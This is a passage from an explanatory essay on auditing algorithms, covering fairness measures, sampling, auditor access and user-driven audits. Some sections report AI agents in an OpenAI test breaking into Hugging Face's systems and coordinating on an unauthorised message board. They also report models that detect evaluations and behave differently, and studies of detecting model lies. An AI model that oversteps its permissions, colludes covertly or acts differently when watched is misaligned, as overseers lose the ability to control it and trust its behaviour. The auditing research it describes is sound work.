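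The company could therefore truthfully report that its tool is equally accurate and calibrated for both groups, while a critic could truthfully report that it selects fewer people from group B and wrongly rejects more of that group's qualified members. The dispute over COMPAS, a reoffending score that ProPublica analysed, was of this kind. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* recounts that Northpointe, which developed the score, answered ProPublica's finding about false positives by saying that its predictions were about equally accurate across racial groups.

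### Why no tool passes every test

The obvious response is to ask for a tool that does well on every measure. Usually there isn't one. Write p for the share of a group that is qualified, v for the qualified share of those accepted, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. It follows from the definitions that

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − FNR)

In the example, p is 50% for group A and 44% for group B. If v and the false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rates would have to differ because p differs. All three measures could be equal across the groups only if the groups had equal shares of qualified people, or if the tool never accepted an unqualified person or never accepted a qualified one.

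Suppose the company closes the 10-point gap in selection rates by accepting another 100 people from group B, chosen at random from the 600 it had rejected. About 20 of them will be qualified. Both groups now have a selection rate of 50%, and group B's false negative rate falls from 27% to 23%. But only 68% of the people accepted from group B are qualified, compared with 80% for group A, and accuracy for group B falls from 80% to 74%. A better tool would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, which would reduce this trade-off but not eliminate it.

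Choosing a measure therefore requires a value judgement about which mistakes matter most. In hiring, a false negative denies a qualified person a job, while a false positive mostly harms the employer. When courts use a score to predict reoffending, a false positive can deprive a defendant of their freedom. An employer who wants "accepted" to mean the same thing for every applicant has reason to prefer calibration. Someone who thinks earlier discrimination explains why fewer members of group B qualify, or who distrusts the employer's definition of "qualified", has reason to look at selection rates, which don't depend on that definition.

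ICLR Blogposts calls the choice of measure political and warns that an audit firm paid by the company it audits will tend to choose measures that the product passes. The essay doesn't establish how often this happens, but the incentive is clear. An auditor can reduce suspicion by announcing the measure before collecting data and by publishing each group's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, from which anyone can calculate the other measures.

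Outside auditors often can't get those counts. Even an employer knows only how the people it hired performed, because it never finds out how those it rejected would have done in the job. Auditors can calculate error rates when they use test cases with known answers, as in tests of face recognition, or when later records show what happened, as they did for ProPublica. Otherwise they have to use selection rates.

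### Could the gap be due to chance?

An auditor sees a sample of a tool's decisions, and a different sample would have given slightly different rates. The standard error describes how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. The variance of the gap, which is the square of its standard error, is the sum of the variances of the two groups' rates. With n queries in each group, the standard error is

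√[0.50 × 0.50 ÷ n + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ n]

With 100 queries per group, the standard error is 0.07, or 7 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 24 points in favour of group A to 4 points in favour of group B. Chance could explain the result, since about 15% of audits this size would find a gap of 10 points or more in either direction even if the tool accepted both groups at the same rate.

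With 400 queries per group, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. A tool with no real gap would show one this large in fewer than one audit in 200. Halving the standard error took four times as many queries, so precise audits quickly become expensive.

Even in the larger audit, the 95% interval for the impact ratio is roughly 0.69 to 0.93, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the tool favours group A but not that the ratio is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. If the true rates were 50% and 37.5%, for a ratio of 0.75, the auditor would need about 2,500 queries per group before the whole interval would typically fall below 0.8.

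The 1978 guidelines allowed for this problem. Under them, a large difference may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. The agencies can then look at results over a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. A smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Practical significance matters because a huge sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. With 40,000 queries per group, an auditor could reliably detect a difference between rates of 50% and 49%, an impact ratio of 0.98.

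All these calculations assume that the queries are independent. An auditor who sends the same 20 applications five times each has 100 responses but only 20 applicants. The repeats help average out a language model's randomness, but they don't show how the tool would treat other people.

### Choosing whom to test

Auditors often face limits on how many queries they can send. De Vos and colleagues compare ways of allocating a fixed number. They study uniform sampling, in which the auditor draws people at random from the whole population, and a form of stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the population into groups and sends the same number of queries for each.

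Sampling groups equally helps most when one group is small. Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants and the auditor can send 800 queries. A uniform sample would contain about 720 people from group A and 80 from group B. The standard error of the gap between the groups would be 5.8 points, so chance could explain a 10-point gap. Splitting the 800 queries equally would reduce the standard error to 3.5 points. The auditor would need nearly 2,200 queries to match that with uniform sampling.

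The stratified sample no longer has the same mix of groups as the applicant pool. Half of the sample comes from group B, so the tool accepts 45% of the sample, compared with 49% of all applicants. To estimate the overall acceptance rate, an auditor has to weight each group's rate by its share of the applicant pool.

A third method, Neyman sampling, divides the queries among the groups to give the most precise estimate. De Vos and colleagues treat it as an ideal to compare the other methods with, since it requires auditors to know in advance how much the answers vary within each group. Knowing this would barely help them audit the invented tool. Yes-or-no decisions with acceptance rates of 50% and 40% vary by nearly the same amount, so an equal split is already close to the best way to measure the gap.

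Stratifying becomes harder as auditors add attributes. Each attribute with two values doubles the number of combinations, so five attributes produce 32. Unless the auditor can pool queries with others, a budget of 800 queries leaves 25 for each combination. At the same acceptance rates, the standard error of the gap between two combinations would be 14 percentage points. An audit can therefore easily miss severe discrimination against, say, older women with disabilities, even if it measures the gaps for age, sex and disability well.

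### False alarms from many comparisons

Auditors who test many groups also risk mistaking chance differences for unfairness. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme no more than 5% of the time. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons on a tool that treats every group equally will get one false alarm on average, and has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Some of the gaps that the Office of Legal Counsel says appear in nearly every hiring process would be false alarms.

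The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of 20 comparisons has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. With 400 queries per group to the invented tool, chance would produce a gap of 10 points or more about 0.4% of the time. That is strong evidence if the auditor set out to compare only groups A and B, but it fails the corrected test if this was the most striking of 20 comparisons. About 450 queries per group would be enough to pass.

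Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it easier to miss real discrimination, especially against small groups, whose results are already imprecise. An auditor can reduce this risk by naming one or two main comparisons in advance and treating the others as leads. If a lead looks serious, the auditor can send new queries about that group alone. The published report should give the total number of comparisons, including those in which the auditor found nothing.

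### Test inputs that resemble real people

More queries reduce random error, but they can't correct an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the invented tool accepts 60% of experienced applicants from either group, 40% of newcomers from group A, and 30% of newcomers from group B. Half of the real applicants from group A are experienced, but only a third of those from group B are, so the overall acceptance rates are 50% for group A and 40% for group B.

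| Who the auditor tests | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced applicants only | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| Newcomers only | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 0.75 |
| Half experienced, half newcomers in each group | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 0.90 |
| The real mix in each group | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.80 |

An auditor who used only polished, experienced CVs would find nothing wrong, however many they sent. The third row shows what a paired test would find, because such a test gives both groups the same qualifications. It isolates the 5 points that come from treating similar newcomers differently. The other 5 points arise because fewer people in group B have experience. Whether those points are unfair depends on whether the job requires experience, which the employer would have to show. A paired test and an analysis of real applicants can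 therefore give different numbers and both be correct, as long as the auditor explains what each one measures.

The 1978 guidelines similarly allow an employer with many applicants to keep records on a sample of them only if the sample is large enough and appropriate for the applicant population. They also warn that a special recruiting programme can make the selection rate misleading by attracting minority or female candidates who are unlike the usual applicants from their group.

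Comparing the wrong people can also lose a legal case. In Wards Cove, a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, workers pointed out that most cannery workers were not white while most people in other jobs were. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, the Supreme Court held that these figures weren't enough and that the workers had to identify which hiring practice caused the disparity. An auditor who has only an employer's staff list has the same problem, because the list doesn't show who applied or at which step they were rejected.

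### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

An auditor can choose the right people and enough of them but still check the system against the wrong outcome. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. It gave each patient a risk score, which health systems used as a guide to who needed help, but the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost.

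Cost is a poor substitute for need because the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one has had worse access to care and will cost $8,000 next year, while the other will cost $10,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will give the patient with worse access a lower score. That patient would have to become sicker to reach the same score.

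The auditors compared Black and white patients who had the same score and checked how sick each group was, using signs of uncontrolled illness. This is a calibration test with health as the outcome. If the score had measured need equally well for both groups, patients with equal scores would have been about equally sick. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

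The result depended on the choice of outcome. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". An auditor who compared its predictions only with later costs might have found little to criticise. Equal selection rates wouldn't have shown that the system was fair either. If Black patients are sicker on average, a program that selects the same percentage of each group still leaves out more Black patients who need help.

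The bias reduced the number of Black patients whom the algorithm identified for extra care by more than half. The auditors calculated that correcting the disparity, so that patients with equal scores were equally sick, would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate measures the size of the problem, not the results of an actual reform. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers changed what the algorithm predicted, so in this case the wrong objective was a reason to repair the product rather than abandon it.

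To make the comparison, the auditors needed each patient's score, race and medical records. An outsider who could only invent patients and read their scores could not have learned that real Black patients with those scores were sicker.

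## How much access does an outside auditor need?

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question, though the company usually determines how much they get. The auditors who found the bias in the health-care algorithm needed patients' records, but they could measure the bias without seeing the algorithm's internal calculations. Someone checking whether a company answers auditors honestly may need those calculations but not patients' records.

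### Levels of access

Many AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a series of calculations called layers. An auditor with black-box access cannot see these calculations, while white-box access extends to "the system's inner workings", as Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) explain in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*. In practice there are more than two levels of access, and the table shows what each could add to an audit of a hiring tool.

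| What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the tool accepts each test applicant |
| Output probabilities | How close each decision was, which can reveal a bias too small to change that decision |
| Internal activations, the numbers each layer calculates for a given input | Whether the tool holds information about an applicant's age that the application never stated |
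| Weights, the numbers the model learned in training | A private copy to run, so that the company can't see or alter the queries |
| Training data | Which past hiring decisions the tool learned from |
| Company records, such as logs, internal tests and design documents | How the tool treated real applicants, and what the company knew about it |

Even a small increase in access can save an auditor a lot of work. Suppose a language model, when asked whether to interview an applicant, answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" the rest. An auditor who sees only the answers would have to repeat the request about 400 times to estimate that figure to within 5 points. An auditor who sees the probability of each answer could get it from one query.

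A company can grant some levels of access without others. It can share its logs but withhold its weights, or publish its weights, as developers of open-weight models do, but keep its training data secret.

Companies resist giving access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even query access carries some of this risk, since people have used queries to extract training data and to train imitations of a model.

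### Are outputs enough?

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe that responds to the five limitations they listed.

She accepts three of the limitations but says they don't matter. The first two are that black-box auditors can't study a system's components separately and that their results give developers little help with repairs. She thinks an auditor's job is to establish whether something is going wrong, and whoever fixes it should find the cause. An auditor who also sold repairs would have an incentive to find faults that they could fix. The third limitation is that methods for explaining a system's decisions from outside are unreliable. She agrees, but only because she thinks nearly all explanations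 of algorithms are nonsense.

Casper and colleagues also warned that a system can pass statistical tests of discrimination even though its reasoning is flawed. O'Neil replies that the reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system consistently passes, and that auditors should use several tests rather than one. This is a good answer if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it doesn't, adding tests may only produce more misleading passes.

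Finally, auditors who can't look inside a system have to guess which unusual inputs might cause trouble. O'Neil says she doesn't guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get to see how the system treated actual people. But she gets that data from companies that work with her or through regulators that insist on it, and an outsider who can only send queries doesn't have it. By the table's levels, she has company records as well as outputs, so her reply supports obtaining records more than it supports relying on queries alone.

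Her method also suits some questions better than others. Records of past decisions are excellent evidence of whether a hiring tool has rejected older applicants more often, but they are little help in predicting how a chatbot would respond to an attack that nobody has tried yet. Searching inside the model might help with that.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how far more data or computing power can make up for an auditor's limited access to a model. They simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes and gave them different combinations of the three resources. Access ranged from the model's final answer to all its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. They measured data by the number of queries or, for language models, transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters (the values a probe adjusts as it learns).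 They ran each combination 64 times because chance affects both the test data and the probe's training.

In the first task, the probe estimated the demographic parity gap of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, rewarding unfairness in some and penalising it in others so that the gaps would vary widely. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these, whose gaps they had already measured, and then used it to estimate the gaps of classifiers that were not in its training set. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

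The second task simulated a dishonest company. The researchers trained another 1,500 classifiers. When the auditor asked about one input, the company sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input. It chose the most similar input that received the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The probe had to distinguish these substituted responses from honest ones.

The third task tested whether the probe could detect lies by four language models with published weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each model had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

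The second and third tasks use AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response, or lie, as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap | Error 1 to 3 percentage points lower | Error 4 to 10 points lower, for probes of 10,000 parameters or more | Error 2 to 10 points lower |
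| Detecting manipulated answers | AUROC up from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little beyond the smallest probes |
| Detecting lies | AUROC up by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less for each further layer | AUROC up by 0.17 without hidden layers, by 0.06 with them | AUROC up by at most 0.035 |

Access beyond the outputs hardly helped in estimating the gap, because the gap can be calculated from the outputs themselves. The auditor mainly needs enough of them. With 100 queries and a large probe, the final answers alone gave quite accurate estimates.

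When the answers were manipulated, a probe that received only the classifier's decisions did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it sent. Each false answer was a real output of the model, so it didn't look wrong. Adding the raw score behind each decision raised the AUROC by 0.08, adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first hidden layer raised it by another 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer helps because it is closest to the input and may keep traces of the input that later layers lose.

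When detecting lies, more data could partly make up for less access to the model. A probe with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 scored by a probe with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. A probe with both 3,000 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.98. The value of access also depended on the model. Probes that used only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access that suited one model could be wrong for the other.

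These high scores didn't carry over to other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. Training on more transcripts usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes fit quirks of their training examples. An auditor who expects a model to lie in an unfamiliar way can't rely on such a detector, even with full access.

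The simulations also gave the auditors advantages that real ones lack. To train the probes, the researchers needed hundreds of similar models whose gaps they already knew, or transcripts in which they knew which replies were lies. A real auditor usually has one product and no known answers to train on. If an auditor sent 50 applications from each group to the invented hiring tool in the previous section and compared acceptance rates, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 percentage points. The charts of how the resources trade off also show the best of the 64 runs, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best.

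In other ways, the study may underestimate auditors. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources, and the probes couldn't base each query on the previous answer. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five numerical inputs, so the exact figures won't apply to commercial products. The study also didn't test access to weights, training data or company records, so it doesn't settle the argument between Casper and O'Neil. But auditors can use its results when negotiating access. If a company refuses to show its model's hidden layers, an auditor can accept more queries instead when measuring a gap, but not when checking whether the company's answers are genuine.

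### When auditors and users get different answers

A company has to recognise an auditor before it can deceive them by altering answers. It may already know who the auditor is because they registered for a research account, or it could notice a burst of nearly identical job applications from one internet address. It could then send those queries to a fairer model than the one its customers use, or swap the answers as in the simulation. Making an unfair system appear fair in this way is called fairwashing.

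A company can mislead an auditor without altering any records, by choosing which ones to supply. The invented hiring tool accepts 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The company behind it could give the auditor 400 genuine records from each group, chosen so that 180 in each are acceptances. The auditor would then see a 45% acceptance rate in both groups and find no gap.

A model can also behave differently in a test than in use even if the company is honest. Goyal and colleagues cite 2025 research that found large language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves better when it detects an evaluation would mislead the developer's own testers too.

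The most direct check is to collect the same evidence through the channel the company offers auditors and again as an ordinary user would, with simulated accounts or volunteers. If the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain, the auditor has found either manipulation or a fault in the official channel. This check is impossible when users can't see the outputs, as with Workday's ratings of applicants.

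The auditor can best guard against selective records by drawing the sample or comparing the company's sample with totals from another source. In the example, a public report that the employer accepted 40% of group B would show that the company's figure of 45% was wrong. An auditor who has the model's weights can run the same inputs through the private copy and the public product. Without this check, the company could provide a different model from the one it sells.

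Access to hidden layers helps because a company that gave a false answer would also have to invent a whole set of internal numbers that fit both the question and that answer. This is harder than changing a yes to a no, but still possible. In the simulation, the company did not try to disguise its internal numbers. Goyal and colleagues say that catching a company that did would take a sophisticated probe and consistency checks over many samples.

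### Who can take access away

An auditor can lose access halfway through a project. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Auditors who relied on either could no longer repeat their measurements to see whether anything had changed.

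Companies can also restrict outsiders through contracts. Terms of service often forbid scraping or fake accounts, and Facebook cited its terms when it shut out the Ad Observatory. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that some platforms require researchers to submit their drafts before publication. A company may have a good reason for this, such as checking for personal data, but the requirement also gives it time to object to findings it dislikes.

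Some companies have filed civil suits to stop auditors from gathering data, or resorted to criminal charges under anti-hacking laws, as Inioluwa Deborah Raji describes in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). An auditor with little money may drop a project over the threat of a lawsuit, even one they would win.

One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a guarantee that researchers who follow agreed rules won't face lawsuits or lose their accounts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 call for one by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. The rules matter because a researcher trying to break a model's safeguards looks much like an attacker. A safe harbour would remove the fear of punishment, but auditors would still see only what the company chose to show them.

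Raji's proposal goes further by combining three measures. A national incident reporting system would help decide what to audit first, an independent board would set standards and certify auditors, and regulators would arrange compulsory data access for certified auditors. She suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission could share the access it already has. The drawback is that a reporter or a tenants' group might not qualify for certification.

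### The right to data under Article 40

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act makes some access compulsory by giving researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group on 31 August 2026, bringing the total to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The three have until January 2027 to comply.

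*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get a company's data. They apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts, and to a national regulator for data held inside the company. The regulator vets them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data for research on systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

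The route to internal data is new. The European Commission published the detailed rules in July 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

Most enforcement so far has concerned public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) lists the four failures the Commission identified: X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications poorly, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and forbade them by contract to collect it independently. The US government has since backed Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US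 Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures. X promised free access, faster decisions, and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the planned audit. The Commission clarified several points in response, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Bekavac and Mayer note that by January 2026 the Commission had also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok.

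Researchers have also enforced the right themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, sued X in Berlin for data about elections. In 2025 the court agreed that the organisation could invoke the Act but refused an injunction because the case wasn't urgent enough, as heise online's *Data access for researchers* reported. In February 2026 an appeals court ordered X to provide public data about Hungary's election on 12 April. The order removed X's limits on the volume of data and lasted until 30 June, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. The decision came less than two months before the vote, so researchers who have to sue for election data can easily get it too late.

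A researcher whose application succeeds may still get incomplete data. Bekavac and Mayer ran one simulated account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts, then requested the same posts through the platforms' official research channels. On Instagram, 49% of the posts were missing because their creators had too few followers. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. Bekavac and Palmieri report that the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

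The channels also left out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok's channel supplied 32 of the 186 items that the platform sends to a user's browser. The missing items included moderation labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach. A researcher using this data would underestimate how much harmful material users saw and couldn't tell what the platform had done about it.

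The study used only one account on each platform, both following politics, so the percentages could be quite different for other users, and both companies have since changed their rules. But the study shows that outsiders can test an official channel, and that they need independently collected data to do it. This makes X's promise about scraping especially valuable. Bekavac and Palmieri caution that X has agreed only to stop forbidding scraping by contract, so it may still block scrapers by technical means.

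Article 40 covers only platforms and search engines, so it wouldn't help someone in Mobley's position, even in Europe. The EU's AI Act covers many other AI products, but Hartmann and colleagues found that it gives researchers and civil society no right to data.

### Taking part in a test and controlling it

People can take part in an evaluation without having any say over what it tests. Adan and colleagues used a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) to study twelve African projects that evaluated AI between November 2022 and December 2025. Power includes design authority, which is control over what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. Access covers the terms on which others provide these things, and adequacy is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits its setting.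 Evaluators are independent if they can choose, run, publish and repeat their tests without anyone else's approval.

| Project | Who had design authority | Who had infrastructure authority | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| International test of AI safety in several languages | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
| International test of AI agents | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
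| Uhura, a set of test questions in African languages | African researchers | Outsiders | Partial |
| InkubaLM, a South African language model | African researchers | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study in Uganda | African researchers | African researchers | High |
| SAfriSenti, a South African language project | African researchers | African researchers | High |

Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in both international tests. In the first, it annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the second, it also wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the published reports, the institute leading the exercise ran them. The lead institute's framework and scoring tools also determined the results. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were well placed to notice its errors in Kiswahili,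 but they didn't control the scoring tool.

Design authority alone produced no more than partial independence in any of the twelve projects. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the limited independence either. Canada, a rich country, also had no documented role in running models in the international tests. A Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound used scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor, yet the African participants neither designed the study nor analysed its results.

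AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluations, sets minimum conditions for a single test. Evaluators need to be able to send any query they like, and ideally to have access to the model's internals. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. None of the eight projects that had an African evaluator and tested a model documented all of these conditions. Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would document them all.

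PAAI also considers whether the evaluators could repeat their evaluation. An auditor who relies on free credits from the company under test might meet every condition in AEF-1 this year but be unable to test next year's model. Uhura depended on such credits from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tested.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

The terms of access can matter a lot, as a small, well-resourced inquiry in 2026 shows. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from the evaluator METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

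The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven agreed questions to answer, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies would work.

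The researchers couldn't query the main model behind the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The company could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred.

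In other respects, the access was generous. METR took no payment but received free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI twice extended a planned two-day visit and supplied many more transcripts after the researchers said their data was incomplete. They eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could not have produced such detailed findings without this access. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

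The narrow scope was therefore a greater limitation than the redactions. Measured against the conditions in AEF-1, the researchers had plenty of computing power but little control over what they could ask. They also depended on OpenAI for their tools. Because the transcripts were so long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. Some of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

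METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. Such a law might relieve a pressure on METR's researchers, who knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. California's law on advanced AI didn't even require OpenAI to report the breach because, as Goyal and colleagues explain, its reporting duty covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

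## How do users run audits of their own?

Users don't have to negotiate for access to a product they already use, and they use it in ways that its developers and professional auditors never thought to test. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

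Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for cases where users detect, investigate and try to understand a system's harmful behaviour through their ordinary use of it. They collected 15 cases, examined four closely, and divided the process into four phases: noticing a problem, telling other people, developing and testing possible explanations, and pressing for a remedy. Users can move back and forth between these phases, and some audits end without a remedy.

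Some users who run their own audits are experts. Latanya Sweeney began her study of arrest-record advertisements after seeing one beside her own name, and Joy Buolamwini began Gender Shades after face-analysis software failed to detect her face. Both then switched to formal methods. Other users have no special knowledge of algorithms. For example, a group of small-business owners investigated how the review site Yelp filters reviews.

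### The cropped photographs on Twitter

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted a screenshot to document a fault in the video-call program Zoom, which had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and had erased him from the call. The screenshot showed the two of them side by side. Twitter used an algorithm to crop pictures for its previews, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin.

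Madland posted the picture again with the two sides swapped, and the preview still showed only him, so the algorithm wasn't simply cropping to one side. Other users ran their own tests. One put Barack Obama at one end of a long picture and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other, with enough blank space between them that the preview could show only one. It showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, a user swapped it with Obama's blue one, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

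A Twitter engineer joined the discussion to explain that the cropping algorithm predicted which part of a picture people were most likely to look at, and didn't use facial recognition. Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, but its testers hadn't anticipated how people would use it, so they missed what users found within days.

Twitter soon apologised. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) reports that in May 2021 Twitter removed the cropping algorithm, let people post pictures in any standard shape, and showed them in advance how each picture would look. Twitter then released the old code for its bias bounty.

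An earlier audit of the same algorithm had failed. In January 2019 a user noticed that Twitter's preview of a news article had cut off the heads of both women in a picture but not those of the two men. Few people joined in, and Twitter didn't change anything. Shen and colleagues point out that the users who started the two audits had similar numbers of followers, so that doesn't explain the difference. Without settling the question, they suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racial bias by 2020, and that the later audit spread like a meme because anyone could make their own version of the test. Twitter removed the algorithm more than two years after the 2019 report.

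### Where people look for bias

Famous cases are a poor guide to how people search for bias because they leave out the searches that found nothing. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) therefore studied how 23 people did it. In interviews of about an hour, participants first searched Google Images for things such as a librarian, a "thug" and a wedding, for which the researchers expected biased results, and then made up their own searches. For the next 14 days, they kept a diary of possible harm or bias they came across online, with a screenshot and an explanation for each case. Some of them then met in groups of three to five to evaluate one another's reports.

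Participants submitted 160 reports, 74 from their everyday use of the internet and 86 from deliberate searching. Their own lives strongly influenced where they looked. A plus-size participant noticed that a search for "group of people" showed little variety in body size, and a computer science student thought to check whether "computer scientist" would mostly return men. Another participant noticed that Facebook suggested the reaction "beautiful" only for posts that showed a woman, a feminine figure or a pet. Participants also noticed things the researchers had not anticipated. For example, many remarked that the wedding pictures left out disabled people.

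The number of reports doesn't show how many real problems the participants found. Only 84 of the 160 reports gave any evidence or suggestion that an algorithm was responsible. Participants also disagreed about the same results. One thought the pictures for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while others complained that they didn't. Some participants searched for a term because they expected bias, then concluded with little or no evidence that they had found it.

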